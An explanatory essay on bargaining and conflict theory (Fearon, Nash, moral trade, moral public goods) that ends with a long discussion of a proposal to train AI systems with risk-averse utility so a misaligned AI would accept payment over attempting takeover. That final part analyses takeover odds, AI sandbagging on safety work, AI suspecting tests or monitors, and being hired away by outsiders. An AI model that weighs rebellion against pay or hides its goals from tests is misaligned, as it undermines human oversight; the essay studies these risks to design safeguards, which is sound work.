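Fighting usually has costs as well as risks. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) asks why states ever go to war when they could agree on a division beforehand and avoid the cost. In his example, two people can either split $100 or pay $20 each to fight for it at even odds. If they are risk-neutral, fighting is worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

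More generally, suppose A wins with probability p, and fighting reduces A's utility by c_A and B's by c_B. A accepts a share x if u_A(x) is at least p − c_A, and B accepts the rest if u_B(1 − x) is at least 1 − p − c_B. If both agents are linear, they both accept any x from p − c_A to p + c_B. Agents with diminishing returns are risk-averse, so they accept smaller shares than linear agents do. Both sides therefore always prefer some settlement to fighting.

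The table shows how the range changes with the shape of the curve. Its example comes from *Partial Information and the Puzzle of War*, a lecture on Fearon's model. A has a 40 per cent chance of winning, and fighting costs each side 0.2.

| Utility of a share x | Least A accepts | Least B accepts | A's share in a settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| √x | 4% | 16% | 4% to 84% |
| x | 20% | 40% | 20% to 60% |
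| x^1.5 | 34% | 54% | 34% to 46% |
| x² | 45% | 63% | None possible |

In the last row, returns are so steeply superlinear that the smallest shares the two sides would accept add up to more than the whole. If the sides were evenly matched, an even split would give each a utility of 0.25, while fighting would give each 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. With utility x², the two sides' utilities from any split add up to less than 1, while their expected utilities from a lottery where the winner takes everything add up to 1.

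But such agents still don't need to fight, because tossing a coin for everything would give each an expected utility of 0.5. Fearon mentions Mafia bosses who apparently avoided wars by using a lottery to allocate construction contracts. But the loser of the toss has nothing and could still fight for an expected utility of 0.3. Agents who agree on a split within their range don't have this problem, since each prefers its share to fighting.

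Fearon thinks few leaders have had superlinear returns to territory or power, and suggests Hitler as a possible exception. But people who don't enjoy gambling can have superlinear returns over some range. If two of Bernoulli's prisoners have 2,000 ducats each and each needs 4,000 to buy his freedom, they would do better to toss a coin for all the money than to keep 2,000 each.

### Why agents who could settle still fight

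If a settlement is always possible for agents with linear or diminishing returns, something other than their returns must explain why they sometimes fight. Fearon's main explanations are private information that each side has reason to misrepresent, and agreements that one side would later break. Diminishing returns make both problems less severe but do not remove them.

If both people in Fearon's example are sure they would win, each expects fighting to be worth $80, so no split of the $100 can satisfy both. With costs of 0.2, two linear agents can settle as long as neither puts its own chance of winning above 70 per cent. For two square-root agents, the limit is about 91 per cent.

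Uncertainty about the other side's costs has a similar effect. In the lecture's model, a nation demands a share of the disputed territory, and its opponent accepts or fights. Suppose the nation has a 40 per cent chance of winning and a cost of fighting of 0.2, and its opponent's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If both are risk-neutral, the nation's best demand is 80 per cent of the territory, which leads to war 40 per cent of the time. If the nation's utility is instead the square root of its share, its best demand is about 57 per cent, and the chance of war falls to 17 per cent.

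The second explanation applies when one side is becoming stronger. Suppose B has an even chance of winning a war today, and fighting would reduce its utility by 0.2, so fighting has an expected utility of 0.3. B also expects A to become strong enough to leave it with only a tenth of the territory. If B's utility is linear in territory, that tenth has a utility of only 0.1, so B would rather fight now. Both sides would prefer a permanent even split, but A can't commit to one. If B's utility is the square root of its share, a tenth of the territory has a utility of 0.316, so B stays at peace.

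### Does growth make fighting less attractive?

*Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, an essay on the abundance AI could bring, argues that rivals have less reason to fight over shares when total resources are about to grow enormously. Suppose two parties have equal holdings, the total is about to grow a thousandfold, and utility is logarithmic. An even division raises each party's utility by ln 1,000, or 6.91, while a 90 per cent share raises a party's utility by ln 1,800, or 7.50. Suppose also that a party that tries to take 90 per cent and fails is left with its original holdings. It should then prefer the even division unless its chance of success is above 92 per cent. If the total grew by only half, a 41 per cent chance would be enough to justify the attempt.

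With linear utility and thousandfold growth, the party should try if its chance is above 56 per cent, so the argument depends largely on diminishing returns. But even on a logarithmic curve, moving from 50 to 90 per cent of the total is worth ln 1.8, or 0.59, whatever the total. Growth helps because it gives each party more to lose by fighting, not because it makes the larger share less valuable. In a footnote, the essay adds that most people would care more about doubling their present income than about doubling a huge windfall, which a logarithmic curve doesn't capture.

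The essay recognises that some people value rank or power over others, and that growth doesn't make these less scarce. It also claims that parties with unequal resources could defend themselves securely. If they couldn't, a party with 90 per cent of the resources might later take the rest, and a 50 per cent share would be much less safe than the calculation assumes.

### Who gets the larger share

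Knowing the range of possible settlements isn't enough to predict which one the agents will reach. The mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 that they should choose the division that maximises the product of their gains in utility relative to having no agreement. He derived this rule from several conditions, including that no other division would be better for both agents and that multiplying an agent's utilities by a positive constant doesn't change which division they choose.

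Suppose a linear agent gets a share x of the resources, a square-root agent gets 1 − x, and both get nothing if they disagree. The product of their utilities, x√(1 − x), is largest when 2(1 − x) = x, so the linear agent gets two thirds of the resources and the square-root agent gets one third. If disagreement instead leads to a fight that destroys nothing and gives each agent an even chance of winning everything, maximising (x − 0.5)(√(1 − x) − 0.5) gives the linear agent about 63 per cent.

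Attitudes to gambles affect how agents divide something even when the division itself involves no risk, because holding out for more risks losing the agreement. Starting from an even split, one more percentage point would raise the linear agent's utility by 2 per cent, so it would accept almost a 2 per cent chance of ending up with nothing to get it. The square-root agent's utility would rise by only 1 per cent, so it would accept half as much risk. When the linear agent has two thirds and the square-root agent has one third, another point would raise either agent's utility by 1.5 per cent, so neither is more willing than the other to hold out.

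In 1981 the economists Richard Kihlstrom, Alvin Roth and David Schmeidler proved more generally that when agents bargain over riskless outcomes, Nash's solution is better for an agent if its opponent becomes more risk-averse. Agents with diminishing returns therefore tend to avoid conflict but receive a smaller share of the resources.

*Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes* (Roth and Rothblum, 1982) shows that the result can reverse when the agreement itself is risky. Suppose B has $1 million, and A proposes a project that needs all of it. The project is equally likely to leave them $10 million to divide or nothing. If both have linear utility, Nash's solution gives B $6 million when the project succeeds. If B's utility is instead the square root of wealth, B gets about $6.8 million, because A must offer more to make the risk worth taking. Roth and Rothblum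 find that risk aversion can help a player in this way when an agreement might leave that player worse off than no agreement.

The economist Martin Osborne also finds exceptions in a model of the bargaining process itself. In his model, an agent can be worse off when its opponent is more risk-averse, and an agent may want to appear more risk-averse than it is. So the general result is reliable for Nash's solution when the divisions are riskless, but not for all bargaining.

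A smaller share also matters less to an agent whose returns diminish quickly. Suppose a linear agent bargains with one whose utility is 1 − e^(−1,000x), where x is its share of the resources, and disagreement leaves both with nothing. The Nash bargaining solution gives the second agent 0.7 per cent of the resources and the linear agent the other 99.3 per cent. The second agent's utility is still 0.999, close to the maximum of 1.

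### Trade between moral views

In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) argues that agents who want to use resources for different moral ends may do better in expectation by compromising than by fighting for everything. The gains are largest when one view has rapidly diminishing returns to resources and another has linear returns.

*Convergence and Compromise* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), a later essay in Forethought's *Better Futures* series, gives an example with two groups. One group thinks common-sense utopia has most of the value a future could have, and the other consists of total utilitarians. If the first group gets the Milky Way and the second gets the other 20 billion galaxies within reach, both get nearly everything they want. Even if the first group needed a thousandth of all resources, the total utilitarians would get 99.9 per cent of the value they could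 hope for.

How much each group gains depends on what would happen without a deal. If they would have fought for everything at even odds, a deal takes each from about half of the value it could hope for to almost all of it. But if each already had a secure half of the galaxies, the common-sense group wouldn't need a deal. It could give up nearly all its galaxies and lose little value, but the total utilitarians would have to offer it something in return.

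MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest several things the groups could offer in a trade. People may care more about our solar system than about distant galaxies, want resources sooner, or prefer particular kinds of planet. They may also differ in their attitude to risk, which matters because it might be impossible to know in advance whether aliens have already settled a distant galaxy. Suppose a claim to 50 distant galaxies has a 10 per cent chance of yielding all of them and otherwise yields nothing. A group with linear returns values the claim at five galaxies, while a group with square-root returns values it at half a galaxy. If the second group holds the claim, it can sell the claim to the first for one nearby galaxy, and both gain.

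Two groups with rival linear views have less to gain from trade. If a galaxy put to one view's best use has no value on the other, every galaxy one group gains is one the other loses. Both groups can gain only if some use of resources has considerable value on both views. MacAskill and Moorhouse call such a use a hybrid good. For example, people who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom might create a society whose members are both blissful and wise.

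If a hybrid achieves 90 per cent of the best possible value on each of two views, two groups with half of the resources each can go from 50 to 90 per cent by using everything for the hybrid. Both groups can also gain from a hybrid that suits one view better. If it achieves 90 per cent on one view and 30 per cent on the other, the groups can use 63 per cent of the resources for it and the rest for the second view's ideal, which gives each group about 56 per cent. In general, both groups can gain if the hybrid's two percentages add up to more than 100.

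MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that such hybrids will often exist for linear views, because the best use of resources on each view may be very specific. People with similar views can even have less to trade than people with different ones. If two people care about worship but believe in different gods, a single act of worship can't satisfy them both, whereas either of them might reach an agreement with an environmentalist.

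If linear views gain little from trading with each other, the resources that each view starts with become important. Today, people who care about the whole cosmos are unusually likely to be altruists. But once people are rich enough, many others may have linear preferences too. MacAskill and Moorhouse roughly guess that if one person in a thousand has altruistic preferences, such people would make up about one in a hundred of those with linear preferences of any kind. Without trade, most of the cosmos would then go to non-altruistic ends.

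### Moral trade today

*Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) introduced the term "moral trade" for trade made possible by differences in people's moral views. In one example, Victoria is a vegetarian who wants to reduce animal suffering, and Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty. Paul agrees to stop eating meat if Victoria gives 1 per cent of her income to help the poor. Both think the exchange makes the world better. It doesn't depend on diminishing returns, because each person asks the other for only a small sacrifice.

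Ord's next example shows that even people with directly opposed aims can gain from trade. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun-rights charity, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun-control charity. If the two gifts cancel out, both would prefer to send the $2,000 to Oxfam, which they both support. The trade can work even if each believes their own side's campaigners are twice as effective. Each then thinks the two gifts together are worth $500 to their own side, so they should agree if both think a dollar to Oxfam is more than a quarter as good as a dollar to their own charity.

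Rebecca and Christopher gain because they would otherwise have used their money against each other. Groups in space with rival linear views would gain for the same reason if they would otherwise spend part of their resources on fighting or on undoing each other's work. This reason would apply less if each group just used its own galaxies.

A lottery could help two people cooperate even when neither wants to join the other's project. Suppose each does 3 units of good, as each judges it, when they work alone. If they work together on one person's project, that person counts 10 units of good and the other counts 2. Each would rather work alone than help with the other's project, but a coin toss to choose the project gives each an expected 6 units. Alternatively, the person whose project they choose could redirect some donations to the other's preferred charity. Ord thinks that such side payments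 will usually be better for both than a lottery, unless the value of the payments changes sharply with their size.

Ord thinks the main practical obstacle is trust. Receipts could show Paul that Victoria makes her donations, but he also has to trust that she wouldn't have made them anyway. Ord suggests short agreements between people who know each other well.

There have been a few organised attempts at such trades. In the American presidential elections of 2000 and 2004, websites helped people in different states to swap votes. A supporter of Ralph Nader in a closely fought state could vote for Al Gore while a Gore supporter in a safe state voted for Nader. A website called Repledge planned to cancel out equal donations to the two main parties in 2012 and send the money to charity, but it closed before any trades took place, presumably because of unresolved legal questions.

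### Moral public goods

Oxfam was a good compromise because Rebecca and Christopher both valued it. Many people who each care slightly about the same thing can gain far more from compromise than two people can. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future*, which MacAskill wrote with Tom Davidson and Mia Taylor in 2026, gives an example with a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each person can fill their galaxy with simulations of themselves or with something that everyone values, such as flourishing civilisations. Everyone values both linearly, but values simulations of themselves a thousand times as much as the shared good, and doesn't care about simulations of anyone else.

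Each person values a galaxy of the shared good at 1 unit and a galaxy of copies of themselves at 1,000. If they act alone, each person makes copies and gets 1,000 units. If they all produce the shared good instead, each person gets a million units, one for each galaxy. Everyone is then a thousand times better off by their own values, which are as selfish as before.

Goods like this are called moral public goods. If n people each value a private good k times as much as the shared one, switching everything to the shared good multiplies each person's value by n/k, so they gain only if n is larger than k. By contrast, two linear views that trade through a hybrid can at most double their value from an equal start. A hundredfold gain would require a hybrid that was nearly ideal for a hundred views at once.

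Each person would rather leave the work to others. Someone who makes copies of themselves while everyone else produces the shared good gets 1,000,999 units, slightly more than the million they would get by contributing. If everyone reasons this way, each ends up with 1,000. The article credits the economist Milton Friedman with first noticing the problem. In 1962 he wrote that people might all be willing to help the poor if they could be sure others would too.

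Governments usually solve free-rider problems with taxes. Voluntary contracts might work if people could easily make binding commitments, but according to the article, free-riding is surprisingly hard to prevent. With advanced technology, people might change their values so that they no longer wanted the shared good and could refuse to pay for it. People could avoid the problem by cooperating with distant agents who reason similarly, if they accept the decision theory behind such cooperation.

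The gains could be as large as the example shows, but the shared good need not be morally good. According to the article, people might agree to punish wrongdoers excessively or to leave vast regions of space empty. They might also cooperate within smaller groups. If a nationalist values national projects a hundred times as much as a universal good, and a billion compatriots feel the same, cooperating with them is worth ten times as much to the nationalist as cooperating with all 10 billion people.

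### When people have mixed motives

Most people have some wants that a modest amount of money can satisfy and others that it can't. Economists model this with a quasilinear utility function, U = f(x) + y, where x is spending on the first kind of want, y is spending on the second, and f is concave. Such a person spends money on the first kind until another dollar there would add no more utility than a dollar spent on the second, then spends the rest on the second.

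For example, if f(x) = 50,000·ln x, the slope is 50,000/x, which falls to 1 when x is $50,000. If three people all have these preferences, one with $40,000 spends it all on x, one with $100,000 spends half of it on y, and a billionaire spends 99.995 per cent on y.

If people's returns to comfort diminish faster than their returns to doing good, enormous wealth could make even those with weak altruistic motives behave almost like saints. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that if people deliberately decide how to use the universe's resources, most would probably go to whichever preferences have the most slowly diminishing returns. But those preferences needn't be altruistic. Someone might want to have twice as many years of bliss, own galaxies as collector's items, build endless shrines to themselves, or have more galactic works of art than a rival.

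MacAskill and Moorhouse put the total wealth of billionaires at about $16 trillion. A real return of 5 per cent would give billionaires $800 billion a year without reducing that wealth, but they give away only about $50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of that return. MacAskill and Moorhouse take this as weak evidence that much greater wealth wouldn't greatly increase the share people spend on altruism. The evidence is weak partly because billionaires don't spend all the rest on comfort. A billionaire who reinvests the money may want power or may plan to give it away later, and annual donations don't show which.

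The moral public goods article combines mixed motives with cooperation. Its example has 10 billion people with $100 trillion in total. Each person's utility is √x + 0.025y + 5 × 10⁻¹²·g, where x is what they spend on basic comforts, y is what they spend on copies of themselves, and g is what everyone together spends on the shared good.

- A dictator who owns everything spends $400 on comforts and the rest on copies of himself.
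- If everyone has $10,000 and acts alone, each person spends $400 on comforts and $9,600 on copies.
- If everyone has $10,000 and they act together, each spends $100 on comforts and $9,900 on the shared good. Utility per person rises from 260 to 505.

Acting together makes the shared good much cheaper for each person, because each dollar a person agrees to give brings 10 billion dollars in total. Forethought concludes that spreading power widely while keeping the ability to tax and coordinate could direct far more resources to shared goods.

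This conclusion depends on the shape of people's preferences. Suppose each person cares most about their first $5,000 of private spending and not at all about any beyond that. Ten billion people would spend $50 trillion on themselves before funding anything shared, while a dictator with the same preferences would spend only $5,000. Dividing wealth equally would then halve the money available for shared goods, even with perfect coordination.

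People may also spend a fixed fraction of their money on each kind of good, whatever it costs. Forethought thinks this describes most people's behaviour today, since they rarely give a much larger share of their income after learning that charities are more effective than they thought. Nash's solution can produce this pattern within one person. If one part of a person cares only about private goods and another only about shared ones, and both have the same square-root curve, the person spends half their money on each, and growing richer or coordinating with others wouldn't change that split.

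### Threats and other obstacles

People who can trade can also threaten each other. Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so Alice could threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. Unlike an ordinary trade, this leaves Bob worse off than if Alice had never existed, whether or not he gives in. MacAskill and Moorhouse think threats to cause harm are more worrying than threats to withhold something good, because they usually give more leverage for the same amount of resources.

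Even a few executed threats could matter a great deal. Suppose 1 per cent of all resources are used to carry out threats, producing the worst possible outcomes. On a linear view that weighs goods and bads equally, the future loses only 2 per cent of its potential value, half from the missing goods and half from the bads. If bads weigh a hundred times as much as goods, the future is worse than nothing.

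A view with an upper limit on value can take few resources to satisfy and still be very vulnerable to threats. Suppose Bob controls 100 star systems full of good lives, and Alice threatens to fill one more with misery. On a linear view, Bob should give up at most one system to prevent this. With the earlier function v(x) = 1 − e^(−x), the answer depends on whether he counts goods and bads separately or together. If he counts them separately, the misery would lower the value of the future from almost 1 to 0.368. Half a star system of good lives has a value of about 0.39, so he should be willing to give up 99.5 of his 100 systems. If he counts them together, he should again give up at most one system, and losing it would barely lower the value of the future.

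MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore expect trade to produce a mostly great future only in some cases. If people carry out threats on a small but meaningful scale, prospects are best on bounded views that count goods and bads together and don't weigh bads much more heavily than goods. If society can prevent threats, they think trade would serve every kind of bounded view well, but not linear views. They recommend trying hard to prevent threats, even if this requires large sacrifices, and giving a small share of resources to views that are easy to satisfy.

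Preventing threats may be difficult. People with good values may be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody ever carried out a threat. Laws against blackmail help, but it is hard to say what they should cover. For example, Bob can legally tell Alice that he will be sad unless she gives him money, even if his sadness would distress her. Cooperation can also make a group a more attractive target, since an extortionist needs to find only one thing that all its members hate.

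Trade could also fail without threats. If only a few people hold power, there may be nobody among them who holds the right moral view and can trade on its behalf. A majority could ban something that it cares little about but a minority values highly, instead of letting the minority pay for it. Voters might also support policies mainly to show loyalty to their group.

The outcome of a bargain also depends on when it happens. If people with quasilinear preferences bargained today, many might be content with enough to satisfy their wants that have quickly diminishing returns, and leave most of the distant resources to others. Once they are very rich, they will have satisfied those wants and will bargain like linear agents. Anyone with a linear moral view therefore has a reason to seek agreement early. But an early agreement would divide the universe before people have had time to work out what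 they value.

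## Giving AI systems diminishing returns to resources

An AI system whose goals differed from people's might have to choose between fighting them for resources and accepting a settlement. A system with rapidly diminishing returns to resources would settle for much less than one with linear returns. *Risk-Averse AIs*, which Elliott Thornley and MacAskill published in June 2026, proposes that developers train AI systems to have rapidly diminishing returns to their own resources. If a system then turned out to have the wrong goals, people could afford to pay it to cooperate.

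The proposal addresses a worry that Stephen Omohundro raised in 2008, when he argued that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to acquire resources, since resources help with almost everything. Thornley and MacAskill cite this argument and Carl Shulman's 2010 paper on the subject, *Omohundro's "Basic AI Drives" and Catastrophic Risks*. They grant that it might be better to build AI systems that don't care about acquiring resources at all, but they think this could be extremely difficult, partly because systems need to acquire resources to complete many of their training tasks. They therefore propose shaping the drive to acquire resources instead of removing it. They also think risk aversion is plausibly a large part of why people rarely try to take over the world.

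### The price of cooperation

Suppose a misaligned AI, meaning one with goals its developers didn't intend, values resources linearly and thinks it has a 50 per cent chance of taking over the universe. To persuade it not to try, people would have to offer it more than half the universe if it is certain they will keep their promise, and more than 98 per cent if it thinks there is only a 51 per cent chance they will. People would lose most of what they hoped to keep, the AI could use its share to seize the rest, and it might not believe the offer.

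Now suppose the AI's utility is u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w), where w is the value of its resources in dollars, including the present value of future payments. A failed rebellion leaves it with nothing. A successful one gives it a utility of almost 1, however much the universe is worth, so rebelling has an expected utility of 0.5. If the AI thinks it has a 51 per cent chance of receiving $x for cooperating, then cooperating has an expected utility of 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)). This is more than 0.5 when e^(−0.01x) is less than 1/51. So x must be more than 100 × ln 51, or about 393.18, and an offer of $394 is enough. *Risk-Averse AIs* converts this into a wage of about 10 cents a day, assuming that the AI discounts future payments by 10 per cent a year.

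In general, if p is the AI's chance of a successful rebellion and q is its chance of payment for cooperating, the offer must exceed (1/α) × ln(q/(q − p)). The table gives some examples, rounded up.

| Chance that rebellion succeeds | Chance of payment | Offer needed if α = 0.01 | Offer needed if α = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | $12 | $118,000 |
| 50% | 90% | $82 | $811,000 |
| 50% | 51% | $394 | $3.94 million |
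| 89% | 90% | $450 | $4.50 million |
| 90% | 90% | No offer is enough | No offer is enough |

Making α ten thousand times smaller makes every offer ten thousand times larger, but $3.94 million is still tiny compared with half the universe. Developers could therefore miss the intended degree of risk aversion by a wide margin and still make a deal.

The proposal depends on the AI's utility having an upper limit that it can nearly reach with a sum people can afford. Diminishing returns alone would not be enough. Suppose a rebellion has a 50 per cent chance of gaining the AI resources worth $10³⁰, and its utility is ln(1 + w), where w is the dollar value of its resources. If it trusted people completely, it would cooperate for about $10¹⁵. If it thought there was only a 51 per cent chance of payment, people would have to offer it about a quarter of the $10³⁰.

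The total cost also depends on how many copies of the AI are running and what they care about. If every copy cares about payments to the others as much as payments to itself, a single wage of 10 cents a day is enough, but if each copy cares only about itself, each needs its own wage. *Risk-Averse AIs* recommends paying every copy to be safe. For a million copies, this comes to $100,000 a day if α is 0.01, but $1 billion a day if α is 0.000001, because each copy then needs about $1,000 a day. Thornley and MacAskill argue that a day's work by a superintelligent system would be worth much more than $1,000, and that developers could defer payment or run fewer copies of a system that had revealed its misalignment.

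At the lower wage, they recommend paying tens, hundreds or thousands of times more than necessary. This would protect against misjudging the AI's risk aversion or its confidence in winning. AI systems might also have interests that matter morally, in which case higher pay could be the right thing to do. If the AI turned out to be aligned, it would probably spend the money on things people value anyway.

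Payment could also get useful work out of a misaligned AI, which might otherwise deliberately underperform at tasks that make rebellion harder. Suppose that solving a problem in AI safety would reduce the AI's chance of a successful rebellion from 50 to 49 per cent. An AI with linear returns would want almost 2 per cent of the universe in return for solving it, while one with α at 0.01 would want $1.99. If nobody can yet judge the quality of the work, developers could promise to pay once they can judge it. If that takes five years, the $394 grows to about $633 at the same discount rate.

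An AI that is cautious with its own resources could still take risks on someone else's behalf. Most hedge fund traders are risk-averse about their own wealth, but their employers set salaries and bonuses so that their trading is closer to risk-neutral.

### Why CARA, and how much of it

CARA appeals to trainers mainly because a CARA agent's wealth doesn't affect its choices. To reward logarithmic behaviour correctly, a trainer would need to know how rich the AI believed itself to be. CARA avoids this problem even if the AI's wealth is uncertain. Let X be the payout of a gamble and Z the uncertain value of everything else the AI expects to have. If X and Z are independent, the average of e^(−α(X + Z)) is the average of e^(−αX) multiplied by the average of e^(−αZ). The second factor is the same for every option, so it can't change which one is best.

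A trainer therefore doesn't need to know what the AI has earned, what it expects to earn, or whether it counts other copies' money as its own. According to *Risk-Averse AIs*, CARA is the only kind of risk aversion with this property. Under CARA, the AI also doesn't become more willing to rebel as its wages accumulate. By Samuelson's result about repeated bets, many copies have no reason to agree to act as though they were risk-neutral.

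Too much risk aversion would encourage petty theft. Suppose an AI can either cooperate for a 51 per cent chance of $394 or steal $10 with a 99 per cent chance of getting away with it. With α at 0.01, cooperating has an expected utility of 0.500 and stealing 0.094, so the AI cooperates. If α were above about 0.07, it would steal. At α = 0.1, stealing has an expected utility of 0.626, and no payment, however large, could raise the expected utility of cooperating above 0.51 unless the AI thought it more likely to be paid. So α can be thousands of times smaller than 0.01 without making deals impossible, but in this example it can't be ten times larger.

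### AI systems that expect to win

No payment can deter an AI that is more confident that a takeover would succeed than that people would pay it, so the proposal offers little protection against an extremely powerful system of this kind. Thornley and MacAskill reply that less powerful systems will come first, including the same system earlier in its training. An AI at that stage might suspect that an apparent opportunity to take over was a test, or that monitors were watching. People could pay it to reveal its goals and help align its successors.

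A reply in the online discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs* argues that even a powerful AI would be reluctant to rebel. With α at 0.01, a salary with a present value of $800 has a utility of 0.9997, so the AI would give it up only for a chance of success above 99.97 per cent. But this assumes that the salary is certain. If the AI thought it had a 90 per cent chance of receiving it, a 90 per cent chance of success would be enough.

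This gives people a strong reason to make their promises credible, which may be difficult. Developers control nearly everything an AI sees, and both they and users will probably make fake offers to AI systems. An AI asked to wait years for its money might also expect society to change too much for anyone to pay. *Risk-Averse AIs* suggests actually paying AI systems, both during and after training, to build a long record of kept promises. Companies could also set aside channels in which they never make fake offers, or establish a charitable trust with a legal duty to meet reasonable requests from AI systems. Promises of small payments are also more credible, because the AI would know that people could easily afford them.

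An outsider might try to hire the AI away from its developer. If the AI thinks it has a 51 per cent chance of receiving $394 from its developer and at most a 50 per cent chance of receiving anything from the outsider, it turns the outsider down, even if the outsider offers the whole universe. Thornley and MacAskill expect developers to be more credible than outsiders, since an outsider's message could be a test and outsiders have no record of paying. But a developer who lost the AI's trust could be outbid in the same way. If the AI thought the outsider had a 52 per cent chance of paying and the developer a 51 per cent chance, the outsider could hire it for $396, and the developer couldn't outbid that at any price.

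Some critics think it would be useful if misaligned AI systems rebelled early and failed. A reader of Forethought's newsletter asked whether risk aversion would remove such "warning shots", so that an AI would rebel only once nobody could stop it. MacAskill replied that if an AI accepted payment to give compelling evidence of its misalignment, this would have a similar effect without the damage. In the discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs*, another critic answered that people would take a failed takeover much more seriously than complicated laboratory evidence obtained through a deal. The critic also worried that companies would refuse to deploy models that took deals and would keep retraining them until one didn't, which might select for more dangerous motives.

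A reply in that discussion points out that an AI with linear returns would try to take over only if it had a real chance of succeeding, perhaps above 1 per cent, which is a large risk to take for the sake of a warning. The reply also suggests a test that anyone with access to the AI could repeat. A person gives the AI some money and instructs it to donate to a particular charity, but says that it can spend the money without any consequences. A misaligned AI with other uses for the money would disobey. The critic still thought that people should probably prefer risk-averse systems to risk-neutral ones, perhaps keeping some risk-neutral ones for experiments.

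### Fear of catastrophe

A CARA curve has an upper limit but no lower one, which could make an AI dangerously cautious. *Risk-Averse AIs* describes an AI that wants to create blue paperclips and prevent red ones, and can do either for a dollar each. Its utility is 1 − e^(−0.01p), where p is the number of blue paperclips minus the number of red ones. A world with 2,000 red paperclips and no blue ones has a utility of about −485 million. The AI would rather have no paperclips than accept a one-in-100-million chance of that world, even if it would otherwise get unlimited blue paperclips.

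Thornley and MacAskill argue that such an AI need not want to take over to rule out catastrophes, because it cares almost as much about making a catastrophe slightly less bad. On a CARA curve, utility falls short of its upper limit by e^(−αp), so 394 extra blue paperclips divide the shortfall by about 51, whatever the AI starts with. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance of a catastrophe with 2,000 red paperclips, which only a successful takeover would prevent. If the AI rebels with an even chance of success, a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe remains. If it cooperates, the full 20 per cent remains, but in 10.2 of those percentage points the AI has received its $394 and made blue paperclips with it. Those points count for only about a fiftieth as much, so cooperating is equivalent to a 9.998 per cent chance of catastrophe without the payment, and the AI narrowly prefers it to the 10 per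 cent chance from rebelling.

For this reply to work, the payment has to keep its value if the catastrophe happens. In a comment on the proposal, Thornley considers an AI that thinks the chance of catastrophe is 99 per cent if it gives honest advice and 50 per cent if it rebels. The AI gives honest advice only if it has at least a 49.5 per cent chance of "banking" its payment, which means using it to get something it values that the catastrophe won't undo. He thinks that almost all goals allow this. For example, an AI that wanted paperclips to exist in the year 3000 could launch some into space.

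The same problem arises with ordinary instructions. If the AI gives itself a 90 per cent chance of banking its payment when a catastrophe happens, it will follow an instruction that makes catastrophe up to about ten times as likely. But an instruction could easily multiply a very small risk by 1,000, and the AI would follow it only if it were more than 99.9 per cent sure of banking its payment. *Risk-Averse AIs* acknowledges that this problem remains. An AI that cared only about human welfare might even try to drive humanity extinct to avoid a tiny risk of something worse. The same problem arose earlier for moral views with an upper limit on goods and no limit on bads. Thornley and MacAskill therefore advise companies not to combine CARA with a goal of maximising welfare without constraints. They think it fits better with a goal of following instructions within set limits, because disobeying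 would then be the catastrophe to avoid.

Rebellion might also attract a risk-averse AI because it makes the future more predictable. A small change today, such as hiring someone to make paperclips, could affect which people meet and have children, and so how many paperclips exist centuries later. An AI that controlled the world would not be exposed to these unpredictable effects. *Risk-Averse AIs* calculates how much they matter if a successful rebellion would yield 1,000 paperclips. Without them, the AI will cooperate if it is paid enough for 392.95 paperclips. If every outcome except a successful takeover has the same unpredictable effects, the AI needs enough for at most 393.18, however large those effects are.

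The increase is small because a failed rebellion leaves the AI just as exposed to accidents as cooperation does, and the result depends on this equality. Let Y be the unpredictable part of the number of paperclips. If the average of e^(−αY) were more than about 2 per cent higher under cooperation than after a failed rebellion, no payment would be enough at these odds. If the AI had a 90 per cent chance of payment, the average under cooperation could be almost five times the average after a failed rebellion before deals became impossible.

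### Whether the preference would last

Most people would find it foolish to prefer a 51 per cent chance of $394 to a 50 per cent chance of the universe, and an intelligent AI might come to agree. Thornley and MacAskill concede that the preference seems unwise but see nothing that would push the AI to change it. The AI's preferences are coherent in that they satisfy all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so nobody can exploit it with a series of trades that each look attractive but together leave it worse off. But coherence may not be enough to keep the preference stable. The AI might also have other goals that the preference obstructs, and could give it up to pursue them.

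That possibility is one reason for paying in real resources. Developers could instead try to make an AI risk-averse about points on a scoreboard, at no cost, but the AI might also want paperclips and be close to risk-neutral about those. *Risk-Averse AIs* conjectures that training with real resources would change the AI's deeper goals. The risk-neutral paperclip-maker described earlier would have to become irrational or mistaken to be risk-averse in resources while keeping its goals, and it would then perform badly at its other tasks.

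Other commenters doubted that one could limit the change to the cases where people want it. A critic in the discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs* recommended giving AI systems good goals first and treating risk aversion as a fallback. Thornley likewise described the proposal as a failsafe in case the attempt to give an AI good goals fails. Another commenter worried that an AI with hidden goals might become too cautious to do anything risky, including accepting a deal that would reveal those goals.

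### Training for a choice that nobody can offer

Developers can't give an AI a genuine opportunity to take over the world and reward it for refusing, so they have to train it on small gambles and hope the lesson carries over. The simplest method is to offer the AI a choice such as $4 for sure or an even chance of $10, reward whichever option has the higher expected utility on the CARA curve, then let the AI spend its winnings. Trainers can vary the prizes, the odds and the setting, and keep some larger gambles out of training to use as a test.

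A second method pays the AI during ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to repeat behaviour that earns a numerical reward. Trainers set each payment so that the AI's utility on the CARA curve rises by a fixed multiple of the reward. Suppose α is 0.01, the AI starts with no money, and a full reward of 1 raises utility by 0.5. The AI then receives $69.31 for a full reward and $28.77 for half a reward. A strategy that earns half the reward for certain has the same expected reward as one with an even chance of a full reward or none. The two strategies also have the same expected utility, although the second pays more on average. Training that moves the AI towards a higher expected reward therefore also moves it towards a higher expected utility.

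This method doesn't require trainers to know the AI's probabilities. But maximising reward and maximising utility always lead to the same behaviour, so an AI could do well in training by caring about reward and ignoring the money. The method also has no effect on risk attitudes if a task has only two possible rewards, since any agent would then maximise the probability of the higher one. *Risk-Averse AIs* suggests letting the AI bet on its own success in such tasks.

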